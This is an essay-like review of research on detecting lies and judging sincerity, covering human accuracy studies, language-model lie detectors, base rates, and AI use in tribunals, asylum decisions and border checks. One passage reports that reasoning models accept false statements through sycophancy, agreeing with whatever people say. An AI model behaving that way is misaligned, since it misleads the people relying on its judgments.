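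## How well people and machines detect lies

Anyone who says that only a mind can detect deception assumes that minds do it reasonably well. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, describe American courts that bar lie-detecting devices and tell jurors to consider a witness's manner, because the official view is that "lie detecting is what our juries do best". Most people also trust their own ability, and in *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, 81.5% of participants said they could detect lies.

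### Judging strangers

Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged statements made by 4,435 others. Usually half of the statements were lies. The judges did not know the speakers and had no training, instruments or way to check the facts. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, partly because of a *truth bias*, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants.

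Seeing the speaker made little difference to how well people detected lies. Judges scored 50.5% when they watched silent video, 53% when they only heard the speaker, and 54% when they could see and hear the speaker. In direct comparisons, people judged better from a written transcript than from silent video. A machine that reads only the transcript of a hearing may therefore miss less than we would expect.

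In 19 studies, people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, did no better than others who judged the same statements. Bond and DePaulo also looked for unusually gifted individuals. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best scores they found were about 75%, no higher than the luckiest of so many people would have reached by guessing. There is no sign of Wittgenstein's experienced judge of sincerity among people judging strangers, though one may exist among old friends, whom these experiments left out.

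Volunteers who lie about nothing important may show few signs of it, but the evidence on whether motivated liars are easier to detect is mixed. In experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges found it slightly easier to spot the lies of motivated speakers. Across all the studies, however, judges were right 53.4% of the time with unmotivated speakers and 53.9% with motivated ones. Wanting to be believed also made people look dishonest whether or not they were lying. On silent video, judges believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and 47% of motivated ones. An honest applicant who may go to prison if the tribunal disbelieves him therefore has good reason to worry that he will look dishonest.

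Bond and DePaulo point out that 54% accuracy is less trivial than it sounds, because it corresponds to a larger effect than most that social psychologists study. People do detect lies better than chance, but not nearly reliably enough for a tribunal that has to decide about one person.

### Why the signs mislead

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) compares two explanations psychologists have offered for these results. People may look for the wrong signs, or the right signs may be too weak to help. Training could fix the first problem. But if the signs are too weak, no observer, with or without a mind, could detect lies well by watching behaviour.

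A *cue* is an observable feature of speech, face, body or text that is more or less common when people deceive than when they are truthful. Bella DePaulo and colleagues collected 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues in *Cues to deception* (2003). Liars were on average less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. According to *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, nearly 75% of the possible cues had no relation to deception, and people all over the world believe in some that don't work, such as avoiding eye contact. Features of what people say, such as how much detail they give, indicated deception better than features of how they look.

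Even the better cues may be weaker than they seem. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to show how publication can exaggerate them. Small experiments sometimes make a cue look strong by chance, and if journals prefer striking results, those experiments are more likely to be published. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that liars give themselves away through microexpressions, facial expressions that last a fraction of a second. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) finds no compelling evidence for his claim, although the US airport security agency made microexpressions part of a screening programme.

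People form an overall impression of a speaker as confident, friendly or nervous, rather than adding up separate cues. The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls this impression *demeanor*. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022), Levine argues that demeanor leads to predictable mistakes because many people's manner doesn't match their state of mind. Some liars are relaxed and give detailed accounts, and some truthful people, including some autistic people, seem shifty. Levine uses himself as an example. He has no visual memory, so he can't describe what something he witnessed looked like, and a listener who expects vivid detail might take him for a liar.

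People sense subtleties of glance, gesture and tone, and often agree about them. But someone who strikes everyone as sincere may give that impression whether or not they are telling the truth. This is a problem for the idea that sincerity shows in subtleties that only a fellow human can sense.

### Believing by default

Outside the laboratory, nobody asks people to judge whether each statement is a lie. According to Levine's *truth-default theory*, people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious, and the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to them. By his account in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, people's accuracy at detecting lies as they happen approaches zero when nobody prompts them to think about honesty.

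Levine first thought the truth bias was lazy thinking but came to see it as sensible, because most people are honest most of the time. If 95% of the statements a woman hears are true and she believes them all, she is right 95% of the time. If she instead judges each one as well as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review did, she is right about 60% of the time and disbelieves many honest people. Trusting everyone harms her only when somebody lies to her, but then she has almost no protection.

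The same example shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. The trusting woman is 95% accurate, yet she never detects a lie. To judge a person or a machine, we need separate figures for how many lies they catch and how many truths they accept.

Levine found early in his career that people whom he had made suspicious still believed too much of what they were told. Members of a tribunal are already more suspicious than someone chatting with a neighbour, but suspicion makes people consider that someone may be lying without giving them a way to find out.

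### The claim that people know without knowing it

Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues argued in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2014) that people may detect lies better than they can report. They reasoned that primates evolved both to lie and to catch liars, and that conscious thought might interfere with catching them. If they were right, minds would have an ability that ordinary experiments had failed to measure.

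The Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection* describes an experiment by ten Brinke and colleagues. Half of a group of "suspects" stole a $100 bill from a bookshelf, and all of them denied the theft to an interviewer. Participants watched a video of a liar and a video of a truthful suspect. When the researchers asked them directly who was lying, the participants did no better than chance. They then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into the categories "truth" and "lie". Before each word, a suspect's photograph appeared too briefly for them to be aware of it. They sorted a word faster when it matched the suspect, for example when "deceitful" followed the face of a thief. Ten Brinke and colleagues concluded that the participants had unconsciously recognised the liars.

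Newspapers reported the finding widely. Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, warned that advising jurors to trust their instincts could make rational debate very difficult. They reanalysed ten Brinke and colleagues' public data. On average, participants responded 4.4 milliseconds faster to matching words, but the standard deviation of each participant's response times was about 146.5 milliseconds, more than thirty times as much. Averaging thousands of trials can detect such a small difference, but a single response reveals practically nothing about whether the face belonged to a liar.

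Franz and von Luxburg tested this by guessing from each reaction time whether the word had matched the face. One method was right 50.6% of the time and another 49.3%. Even when they chose the best cutoff for each participant after seeing the answers, they reached only about 54%, the same accuracy that ten Brinke and colleagues had called incompetent when people judged consciously. Franz and von Luxburg compare the mistake to guessing people's sex from their weight. Weighing enough people will show that men are heavier on average, but weight is still a poor guide to whether a particular person is a man.

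Franz and von Luxburg's rebuttal shows that this experiment gave no evidence of accurate unconscious lie detection, but they don't claim that such detection is impossible. Ten Brinke's group declined to reply to the published version. In a later article, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) still held that the nonconscious mind may detect lies accurately, and suggested that people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation can damage the accuser's reputation. That could explain why people keep quiet about liars they have recognised, but it doesn't show that they can recognise them.

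### Whether it takes a liar to catch one

The simulation account suggests that people judge whether someone is lying by asking themselves what they would do in the speaker's place. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024) tested whether people do this and whether it helps.

The participants played a card game online. Each player saw the same seven cards, some red and some blue, and the computer picked one at random for each of them. The players then reported the colour of their card. Blue beat red and won money, so a player with a red card had a reason to lie. Afterwards each player rated how honest the other had been.

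The mix of cards is the best clue to whether a report is a lie. Suppose that players with a red card lie a third of the time. If only one of the seven cards is blue, the probability of an honest blue report is 1/7 and that of a false one is 6/7 × 1/3, or 2/7, so two in three blue reports are lies. If six cards are blue, about one in nineteen blue reports is a lie. A participant can work this out without considering the other player's feelings.

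Participants used the cards, but less than they should have. When Zheng and colleagues compared them with a statistical model trained on the true answers, the model gave the cards more weight. Participants also grew more suspicious in rounds where they had lied themselves, although their own lies were not useful evidence about the other player. Those who relied most on the cards were the best at telling lies from truths. Relying on their own conduct was not associated with doing better, so a detector that had never been tempted to lie would not have been at a disadvantage in this game.

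In *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), 51 adults sat in small groups and took turns giving true or false opinions on subjects such as a smoking ban, while the others judged whether they were lying. The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge could each win £50. The better liars were also better at detecting lies, and neither skill seemed to depend on general or emotional intelligence. Knowing how to lie may help people recognise other people's lies. But both skills might also depend on knowing what sounds convincing, which a person or a language model could learn from what other people say. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and card games and opinions about smoking are both very different from a plea of conscience.

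### What raises accuracy

People catch liars in ordinary life, but rarely by watching them. When a team led by Hee Sun Park asked people how they had discovered a lie, they mentioned information from others, physical evidence and confessions, but seldom the liar's behaviour. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) cites this finding and adds an experiment on what people can learn from a speaker's situation.

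In one experiment, 32 students had to watch a clock for fifteen minutes, which they found very boring. Each student then had to describe a favourite or least favourite school course on camera, and could claim either to like it or to dislike it. An instructor explained that one claim would mean another fifteen minutes with the clock, while the other would let the student leave at once. All 32 students made the claim that let them leave, which was a lie for half of them.

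Other students then judged who had lied, with access to different parts of the recordings.

| What the judges saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| The student's description, with sound | 58% |
| The student's description, without sound | 51% |
| The instructions only | 97% |
| The instructions and the description, both with sound | 99% |
| The instructions, and the description without sound | 76% |

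In the last row, people judged almost perfectly from the instructions alone, but when they also saw a silent video of the speaker, many relied on what they thought they could see instead of what they knew. Bond and colleagues had designed the incentive to be irresistible, so a motive reveals less in ordinary life than their figures suggest. At the tribunal it would reveal very little, because a sincere pacifist and a frightened man both gain from saying that they are pacifists.

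In such cases the tribunal needs evidence. Levine advises interviewers to ignore cues and demeanor, investigate first, and then ask questions whose answers they can check. He distinguishes counting details from understanding them. Somebody can count twenty details about a Quaker meeting, but can't judge them without knowing whether it met on Sundays, who kept the keys and whether the roof leaked that winter. Police interviewers can also let a suspect give his account before they reveal their evidence. If the tribunal has a letter in which the applicant asked for an officer's commission, it should ask about his earlier attitude to the army before it produces the letter. A liar may then contradict the letter by denying that he ever wanted to join, when an honest applicant could say that he had changed his mind.

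The same approach seems to work against fraud. *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* describes a survey of people who had nearly fallen for a fraud. Knowing how fraud works, which doesn't require knowing how the fraudster feels, helped them about half of the time.

On this evidence, having a mind gives people little advantage when they watch a stranger's face, but it may help them a great deal when they work out whether his story could be true. Anyone who argues that detecting lies takes a mind should therefore base the argument on checking stories. Checking a story requires understanding it and knowing a lot about the world. It could well require thoughts that are about something, though it doesn't obviously require feelings. A machine that can search records and find contradictions is better suited to this work than to reading faces.

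### From the polygraph to language models

The first lie-detecting machines measured bodily responses. A polygraph records signs of arousal such as pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) explains that such devices assume lying produces distinctive, measurable responses. But the record is hard to interpret, because an honest person can be frightened and a trained liar can calm himself or tense up on purpose. Voice-stress analysers did worse than polygraphs. A 2003 review by the US National Research Council found "little or no scientific basis" for them, and in one later field test an analyser identified only 15% of the people being deceptive.

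Language models instead work from content, sometimes combined with sound and pictures. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock gave people and early models, including GPT-4, the same kind of statements to judge. People called 59% to 64% of them true, and the models called 67% to 99% true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models had less truth bias than other models but more than people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, recognised truths well but lies badly. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever someone says.

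David Markowitz and colleagues at Michigan State University and the University of Oklahoma then ran the largest test of this kind. *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, published in the Journal of Communication in 2025, reports 12 experiments with more than 19,000 AI judges. The judges watched or listened to recordings of people and decided who was lying. All of them were the same model, Google's gemini-1.5-flash, playing different characters, so their judgments weren't independent.

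The results depended heavily on the situation. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one experiment the model identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, because it called most statements lies. When people talked about their friends, it called 71.7% of the statements true. Its accuracy was highest here, at 57.7%, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. On interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, it did worse than chance, and its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic.

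That last figure depends on how many of the speakers lie. A judge who catches 85.8% of lies and accepts 19.5% of truths is right about 53% of the time when half of the speakers lie. When one in ten lies, the same judge is right only 26% of the time, because there are more honest people to accuse. Markowitz concluded that AI isn't ready to detect lies, and suggested that theories of how people detect them may apply only to humans. The first conclusion was right about this model, but gemini-1.5-flash was a small, fast model from 2024 and is now several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about what machines can do in general.

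### Reading feelings in the Miami recordings

The blogger Philosophy bear published a much more successful test in August 2026. It uses a collection of videos that researchers at Miami University created in 2017. The videos show 80 people, half of them black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Each person chose someone they liked and someone they disliked, then made four statements, as the table shows.

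| | Speaker likes the person | Speaker dislikes the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Says "I like them"** | True | Lie |
| **Says "I dislike them"** | Lie | True |

Human viewers, who saw the videos, were right 51.8% of the time. Philosophy bear gave transcripts to Ministral-3-8B, a small language model trained only to predict the next word, without asking it anything. Two simple statistical formulas, one for statements of liking and one for statements of dislike, were used to predict whether each statement was true, based on the model's internal activity while it read the statement. Each formula was fitted to seven-eighths of the data and tested on the remaining eighth, in rotation, until every statement had been tested. Together, the formulas classified 74.8% of the statements correctly.

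In a second test, the formulas compared two statements by the same speaker, both claiming to like someone or both claiming to dislike someone, and picked the one more likely to be a lie. They were right for 87.4% of the pairs. OpenAI's much larger ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which read the pairs and answered directly, was right for 69.2%. In a third test, which also included the speaker's other two statements, labeled to show which was true, accuracy was 94.3%. Philosophy bear calls that result provisional because some information about the answers may have leaked into the training data.

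Scores on pairs are higher partly because comparing two statements is easier than judging one. On a standard model of such judgments, a detector that judges 75% of single statements correctly should get about 83% of pairs right. By the same model, ChatGPT's 69% on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single statements. That is still well above the human viewers' score, even though they had the faces and voices as well as the words. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the viewers, because the formulas were trained on hundreds of labelled examples from the same collection and the viewers had no such training.

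The most important result is that the formulas were apparently detecting how the speaker really felt, rather than lying itself. If lying had its own pattern of activity, that pattern should separate lies from truths whether the speaker claimed to like someone or to dislike them. Philosophy bear found that the patterns for the two claims were unrelated or even slightly opposed. Someone who truthfully claims to like a friend and someone who falsely claims to dislike a friend both feel affection for that friend. A formula that detects this affection can catch false claims of liking and of disliking, but only if it is also given what the speaker claims to feel.

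So the method is better described as mindreading than as lie detection, which gives some support to the step in the original argument that links the two. The system caught lies by inferring what people felt, using a program that predicts words and a formula that adds up numbers. Anyone defending the premise that such inference requires a mind would have to say either that Ministral-3-8B has one or that correctly inferring somebody's feelings isn't understanding. The first reply contradicts the claim that machines have no mind. The second may be a fair use of the word "understanding", but it would mean that the system caught these liars without understanding them.

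The finding also limits where the method will work. A formula that detects affection is no use for a lie about where someone was on Tuesday. Even within the collection, a formula trained on claims of liking would fail on claims of dislike. To use the method on objectors, researchers would need many statements about war from men whose real convictions they knew, and a tribunal has no such group of men. The speakers in Miami were also told to lie and lost nothing if viewers disbelieved them. A conscript would have prepared his statement, perhaps with a language model's help.

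Philosophy bear argues that investigators could often collect known truths and lies from the person under suspicion. Studies of human judges offer mild support for using such samples. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges who had seen the speaker before were right about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. A machine can extract far more information from a record of known truths and lies than people do.

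An accurate machine doesn't necessarily make its users accurate. In an experiment reported by PsyPost in 2026, people judged statements with the help of an AI detector. One detector was right 90% of the time by itself, but people who used it were right only 76% of the time. Those who used a weak detector, which was right 54% of the time, reached 57%. People were reluctant to believe the detector when it labeled a statement a lie, apparently because they overrated their own ability and tend to believe others. If a tribunal took a good detector's verdict only as advice, its members might lose much of the benefit by trusting their own impression of the man.

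### Few liars among many honest people

How far anyone should trust an accusation depends on both the detector's accuracy and the *base rate*, the share of people in the tested group who are deceptive. Most experiments set the base rate at 50%, but at a border or in an insurance office it may be very low.

Suppose that 10,000 people each make a statement, 200 of them are lying, and a detector correctly classifies 87% of the liars and 87% of the truthful people. That is roughly the accuracy that Philosophy bear's method reached on the easier task of comparing pairs. The detector flags 174 of the 200 liars, but it also flags 1,274 of the 9,800 truthful people (13%). Only 12% of the 1,448 people it flags are lying.

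The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates and detectors. Each figure is the share of flagged people who are lying.

| Detector | 2% of people lie | 10% lie | 50% lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, as in Bond and DePaulo's review | 2% | 12% | 55% |
| Gemini, in the experiment where it accused nearly everyone | 2% | 11% | 52% |
| A detector that is right about 87% of each group | 12% | 43% | 87% |
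| A detector that is right about 99% of each group | 67% | 92% | 99% |

When few people lie, those whom an unaided person accuses are hardly more likely to be lying than anyone else. A detector with 87% accuracy does better, since a person it flags is six times as likely to be lying as someone picked at random, but that person is still probably honest. The detector is much better at clearing people. Of the 8,552 people it doesn't flag, only 26, or about 0.3%, are lying. An office could save a good deal of work by using it to decide whose papers to check, but if the office punished everyone flagged, most of the people punished would be innocent.

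A second test of the flagged people can narrow down who is lying, but it has to use different evidence from the first, such as a person's employment record or letters from before the war. If a second detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 151 of the 174 liars and 166 of the 1,274 honest people, so nearly half of those flagged twice would be lying. But mistakes often have a common cause. If an honest man's halting way of speaking misled the first detector, it will probably mislead a second one that listens to the same speech.

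The tribunal also doesn't know how many of its applicants are lying. If half of them are, an applicant whom the 87% detector flags is very probably lying, but if only one in fifty is, he is very probably telling the truth. The detector would give the same result in both cases, and so would a perceptive tribunal member who was right just as often.

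## Machines asked to judge sincerity, remorse and belief

Tribunals like the one in the example have existed for more than a century. Asylum officers similarly decide whether an applicant has really converted, and judges and parole boards decide whether an offender is sorry. Governments have begun to use AI in some of this work, so far mostly to prepare files or predict behaviour.

### Conscientious objectors

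The United States has no draft, but members of its military can ask to leave on grounds of conscience. The Department of Defense's *Conscientious Objectors* (2017), an instruction to all the services, requires an applicant to prove by clear and convincing evidence that he opposes war in any form, that his reason is a moral, ethical or religious belief, and that he holds it firmly and sincerely. His history must also show that he isn't just trying to get out of the military.

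The officers therefore need to work out his reasons for refusing to shoot. Correctly predicting that he would refuse isn't enough, because a frightened man might refuse too. They don't have to know how his horror of killing feels. The department also warns them not to reject a belief just because it conflicts with their own.

A chaplain interviews the applicant and writes an opinion on his sincerity, and a mental health professional looks for illness. An officer from outside his chain of command then holds a hearing, and his service's headquarters makes the final decision. They can consider his upbringing, religious activities and demeanor, and the credibility of his witnesses, but they must give "substantial weight" to his conduct. The department also holds that nobody can establish sincerity by applying "inflexible objective standards" to everyone. That is a reason not to use a checklist,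 but less clearly a reason not to use a program that learns from examples.

Approval rates have changed a great deal over time. *Military Personnel* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, shows that the services approved 53% of the 425 applications they processed from 2002 to 2006 and denied 44%. An earlier GAO report found that they approved 80 to 85% from 1988 to 1990 and about 61% in 1991, the year of the Gulf War.

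British tribunals also became stricter. By 24 February 1940 they had heard 8,335 cases, a minister told the UK Parliament (1940). They exempted 13% of the men unconditionally, sent 45% to civilian work and 24% to non-combatant duties in the forces, and rejected 18%. Ernest Bevin later told Parliament that unconditional exemptions had fallen from 8.4% of cases in April to 2.4% in the four weeks after France surrendered. He knew of no evidence that the tribunals had changed their policy.

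These figures don't prove that the tribunals were inconsistent. More men may apply out of fear once a war becomes dangerous, and a tribunal that judged each of them correctly would then approve a smaller share. To measure consistency, researchers would have to give the same applications to several tribunals.

Offices that handle conscientious objection claims now receive far more of them. Yıldırım (2026), *Almanya'da vicdani ret başvuruları 8 ayda 12 bini aştı*, reports 12,102 applications in Germany in the first eight months of 2026, the year a new military service law took effect. The Munich Eye's *Rise in military service objection applications in Germany* reports 16,869 by the end of October, compared with 3,879 in all of 2025. In the United States, a group that advises objectors took on more than 100 new clients between March and May, during the war with Iran. It normally takes on about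 50 a year. Its director described the increase in Mann-Shafir (2026), *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis*. He said elsewhere that the soldiers he spoke to were afraid of killing, not of dying, though he, like a tribunal, had only their own accounts to go on.

### Asylum seekers and converts

An asylum seeker has to show a well-founded fear of persecution, for instance because of his religion or politics. The officer first decides whether to believe his account, then predicts what would probably happen if he went home. That prediction is mainly about what other people would do, such as the police in his country.

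An asylum seeker often has no documents or witnesses, so the officer relies on whether his story is detailed, consistent and in line with what is known about his country. Levine recommends checking these features instead of demeanor, but they can mislead too. A person who has been tortured may remember events in a different order each time, and an interpreter may introduce inconsistencies.

*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, examined how much asylum decisions depend on who makes them. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The cases can't have differed that much if the court assigned them without regard to their merits. Some of the gap may come from disagreements about law or conditions in Colombia, but an applicant's chances clearly depended heavily on the judge.

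Claims of religious conversion come closest to the objector's case. An Iranian who becomes a Christian after reaching Europe may face danger if he returns, so converting also strengthens his case for staying. Interviewers have asked converts to name the apostles or explain Pentecost, but someone who converted to support his claim can learn the answers, and a sincere convert who cares more about prayer than doctrine may not know them. Interviewers have a better chance of learning why someone converted if they ask how he came to believe and what he has given up since.

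But the officer may not have to decide whether he is sincere, because EU law protects someone whose persecutors believe he belongs to a religion, even if he doesn't. A man who was baptised only to get asylum may therefore be in danger if the Iranian authorities take his baptism seriously. His sincerity still matters in predicting whether he would worship openly at home, but even a machine that judged it perfectly could not predict from that alone what the authorities would do.

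Courts have also limited the methods officials may use to look for hidden facts. Hungarian officials had a psychologist test a Nigerian man who said he was gay. The tests included interpreting inkblots and drawing a person in the rain, and the psychologist concluded that they did not confirm his claim. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that officials could not use such tests to establish his sexual orientation. Officials may still use expert reports if the methods are reliable and respect the applicant's rights, but they can't base their decision on a report alone. A program that scored converts for sincerity would raise the same questions.

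### Remorse

A judge who considers remorse has to decide whether an offender feels bad about what he did, and whether he feels bad for the victim or only for himself. He may regret the crime because it was wrong or because the police caught him, so the judge needs to explain why he regrets it. If she also wants to know how deeply he feels it, she may need some idea of what guilt is like. Parole boards sometimes use remorse to predict that a prisoner won't offend again.

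Judges commonly assess remorse by looking at the offender's apology, his demeanor in court, whether he pleaded guilty and what he has done for the victim. Drugs can alter demeanor. In Nevada in the 1980s, the state made David Riggins take a heavy dose of an antipsychotic drug during his trial for murder, and the jury sentenced him to death. When the US Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 1992, Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that such drugs can flatten a defendant's reactions, and that jurors deciding on a death sentence may mistake this for a lack of remorse.

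Connecticut judges interviewed by Rocksheng Zhong and colleagues for *So You're Sorry?* (2014) also disagreed about how to recognise remorse and how much it should matter. Some took a behaviour as a sign of remorse that others took as a sign of its absence. A machine trained on such judges' decisions would learn an average of conflicting opinions.

Predictions of reoffending are easier to check because researchers can count new offences. For *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), June Tangney and colleagues questioned inmates of an American jail and followed them after release. Inmates more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year. This supports the idea that remorse matters for parole, but proneness to guilt on a questionnaire isn't the same as looking sorry at a hearing.

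In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), the best-known study of consistency in parole decisions, Shai Danziger and colleagues examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The study doesn't address remorse directly, but it found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session and returned to about 65% after a meal break. Critics pointed out that the order of cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come at the end of a session. The effect of hunger or tiredness is therefore probably much smaller than it appears.

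### How the law infers hidden thoughts

Criminal courts have dealt with hidden thoughts for centuries, because most serious crimes require intent. The English judge Thomas Brian remarked in 1478 that even the devil doesn't know what a man is thinking. But in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), Lord Justice Bowen said that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, though it may be hard to prove.

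Courts infer intent mainly from what people do. If a man buys poison, looks up the lethal dose and insures his wife's life in the same week, a jury can conclude that he meant to kill her even if he never admits it. Courts once also presumed that people intend the natural consequences of their acts, which made intent easier to prove. Parliament ended this for England in 1967 by requiring juries to look at all the evidence, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that judges may not tell juries to presume intent. In other cases, liability doesn't depend on what the person was thinking. A driver is liable for an accident if a reasonable person would have taken more care.

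Inverse planning infers an aim from a series of acts, so a machine could in principle do the jury's task in the poisoning case. It would need the information that poison kills, that insurance pays, and that people rarely do all three things in one week for innocent reasons, but it wouldn't need to have wanted anyone dead.

Guilt in criminal law usually depends on what someone intended, not why. A son who kills his dying father out of pity and a son who kills for the inheritance both commit murder in most countries, though a judge may sentence them differently. The law's success in judging intention therefore gives only limited support to the idea that outward acts can settle questions of conscience. Two men who refuse military service have the same intention, and a tribunal for conscientious objectors has to find out why each man refused.

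American courts also use outward acts to judge conscience. In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), a Jehovah's Witness first sought a draft exemption as a farmer and offered to grow food for the war effort. Only later did he claim that his religion forbade him to take any part in war. The Supreme Court held that sincerity is a subjective question and that objective facts matter only as evidence of it, then upheld the rejection of his claim because his statements were inconsistent. A language model could find such an inconsistency in seconds. It is harder to tell whether the inconsistency shows insincerity, since he might have come to take his religion more seriously in between.

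American sentencing guidelines treat remorse as something close to a checklist. They recommend a shorter sentence for an offender who clearly accepts responsibility, and judges consider whether he admitted the crime truthfully, gave himself up, repaid the victim or stopped offending. A machine could check much of this from records. But a calculating offender can do all of it without being sorry, so the machine would be checking only whether he had behaved as a sorry person would.

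### The iBorderCtrl trial

iBorderCtrl, a research project to which the EU gave €4.5 million, tried to make a machine judge sincerity. Before their trip, travellers would answer standard questions at home in front of a webcam. The Star's *EU's lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021) describes the interviewer as an avatar. A program would then judge from the travellers' faces and movements whether they were telling the truth. Other parts of the system would check documents, match faces and combine the results into a risk assessment.

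The lie detector came from Silent Talker, a program that Janet Rothwell, Zuhair Bandar and others had been developing in Manchester since the early 2000s. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) explains how it worked. Rothwell showed a neural network a few dozen clips of people answering questions honestly or dishonestly about a staged theft. The later version tracked about 40 features, such as blinking speed and head angle, and looked for combinations shared by the liars in its training data. These were too complicated for anyone to describe. Jim O'Shea, who took over the development, said his team had no model of how the system worked and didn't need one.

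Silent Talker never exceeded 80% accuracy while Rothwell worked on it, and it failed completely when someone wore glasses. In 2012, the team filmed 80 women in Tanzania during online lessons about HIV treatment and condoms, and the program predicted with 80% accuracy who would pass a test on the lessons. The experiment led to Silent Talker's inclusion in iBorderCtrl, although failing to follow a lesson is very different from lying to a border guard. A 2018 paper on the system used a training group of only 32 people, with twice as many men as women and no black or Hispanic participants. The company said it had run several small experiments, some of them confidential, with hundreds of participants in total.

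In October 2018 the European Commission announced a public pilot of iBorderCtrl, a lie-detection system for border checks, and called the project a success story. Volunteers tried it at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia, and the trial ended in 2019. A reporter for The Intercept, who took the test that year on the border between Serbia and Hungary, answered 16 questions truthfully, and the program judged four of the answers false. One person's result can't establish an error rate. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the Commission admitted in reply to his parliamentary questions that the project had not evaluated how many people the program classed as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups.

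Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament and a critic of the project, sued the EU's research agency on 15 March 2019 for access to its papers on the project's ethics, legality and results. By his account, the agency's lawyer told the court that democratic control of research funding was unnecessary, and the agency said that a project can receive EU money even if its methods aren't scientifically recognised.

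On 15 December 2021, the EU's General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour. It held that the public could see passages about the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, but that the companies' commercial interests justified secrecy about iBorderCtrl itself, including its false positives, the risk of discrimination and the measures against it. Breyer then received many documents with large parts blacked out. He appealed, but the Court of Justice refused him full access on 7 September 2023. The law firm De Bandt's *Breyer Case* summarises the case. Breyer takes the ruling to mean that only the tools and technologies a project develops can stay secret.

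In 2021, someone reconstructed text that the Commission had tried to hide in a redacted communications plan. It showed that the project's members had meant to lobby politicians and border authorities for the legal change needed to use the system on travellers. The Commission had said publicly that the project wasn't meant to put a working system into use.

The trial is poor evidence for the view that only a mind can detect deception. Facial signs of lying are weak for human observers too, so even an excellent judge of character who saw only the blinking and head movements would probably have done badly. O'Shea rejected the view that detection requires a mind, telling MIT Technology Review that "machines and humans both have intentionality", or thoughts about things. Even if he is right, measuring blinks gives a program no information about whether a traveller's story could be true.

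### Summaries in British asylum cases

Britain's Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum cases. One summarises the interview transcript, which may run to more than 50 pages, for the official who decides the claim. The other searches and summarises information about the applicant's country. Neither assesses whether the applicant is telling the truth. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, reports that both tools use GPT-4o, a model now several generations old.

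The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots held in 2024. Officials who had AI summaries took on average 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than those without. Specialists had first checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Among officials who answered a survey about the rest, 23% weren't fully confident in them. The evaluation found no difference in the quality of decisions, but the pilots were too small to test fully for effects on different groups of applicants.

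The search tool was given to all asylum officials in July 2025, and the summary tool came into use on 27 April 2026. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that officials can't use the summary tool to decide a claim and have to read all the evidence themselves. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that a human signature doesn't solve the problem, because the tools write new text and so affect what the official notices.

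Checks since the launch have found more faults than the pilot did. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The outcome of the other 19 is unclear. The specialists also score whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for this can't make it fail. The department hasn't published the number of summaries, so Illingworth uses its average caseload to estimate that the specialists check about three in every thousand.

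He also argues that the tool saves time only if officials read less of the transcript. That isn't certain, because someone who knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping. But even an official who reads every page will read it with the summary in mind. Suppose a woman says a guard let her go because he had been at school with her cousin, but only her escape appears in the summary. The official may then find her escape implausible and read her explanation as an excuse, in which case the summary would have affected the judgment of her sincerity even though nobody asked the machine to assess it.

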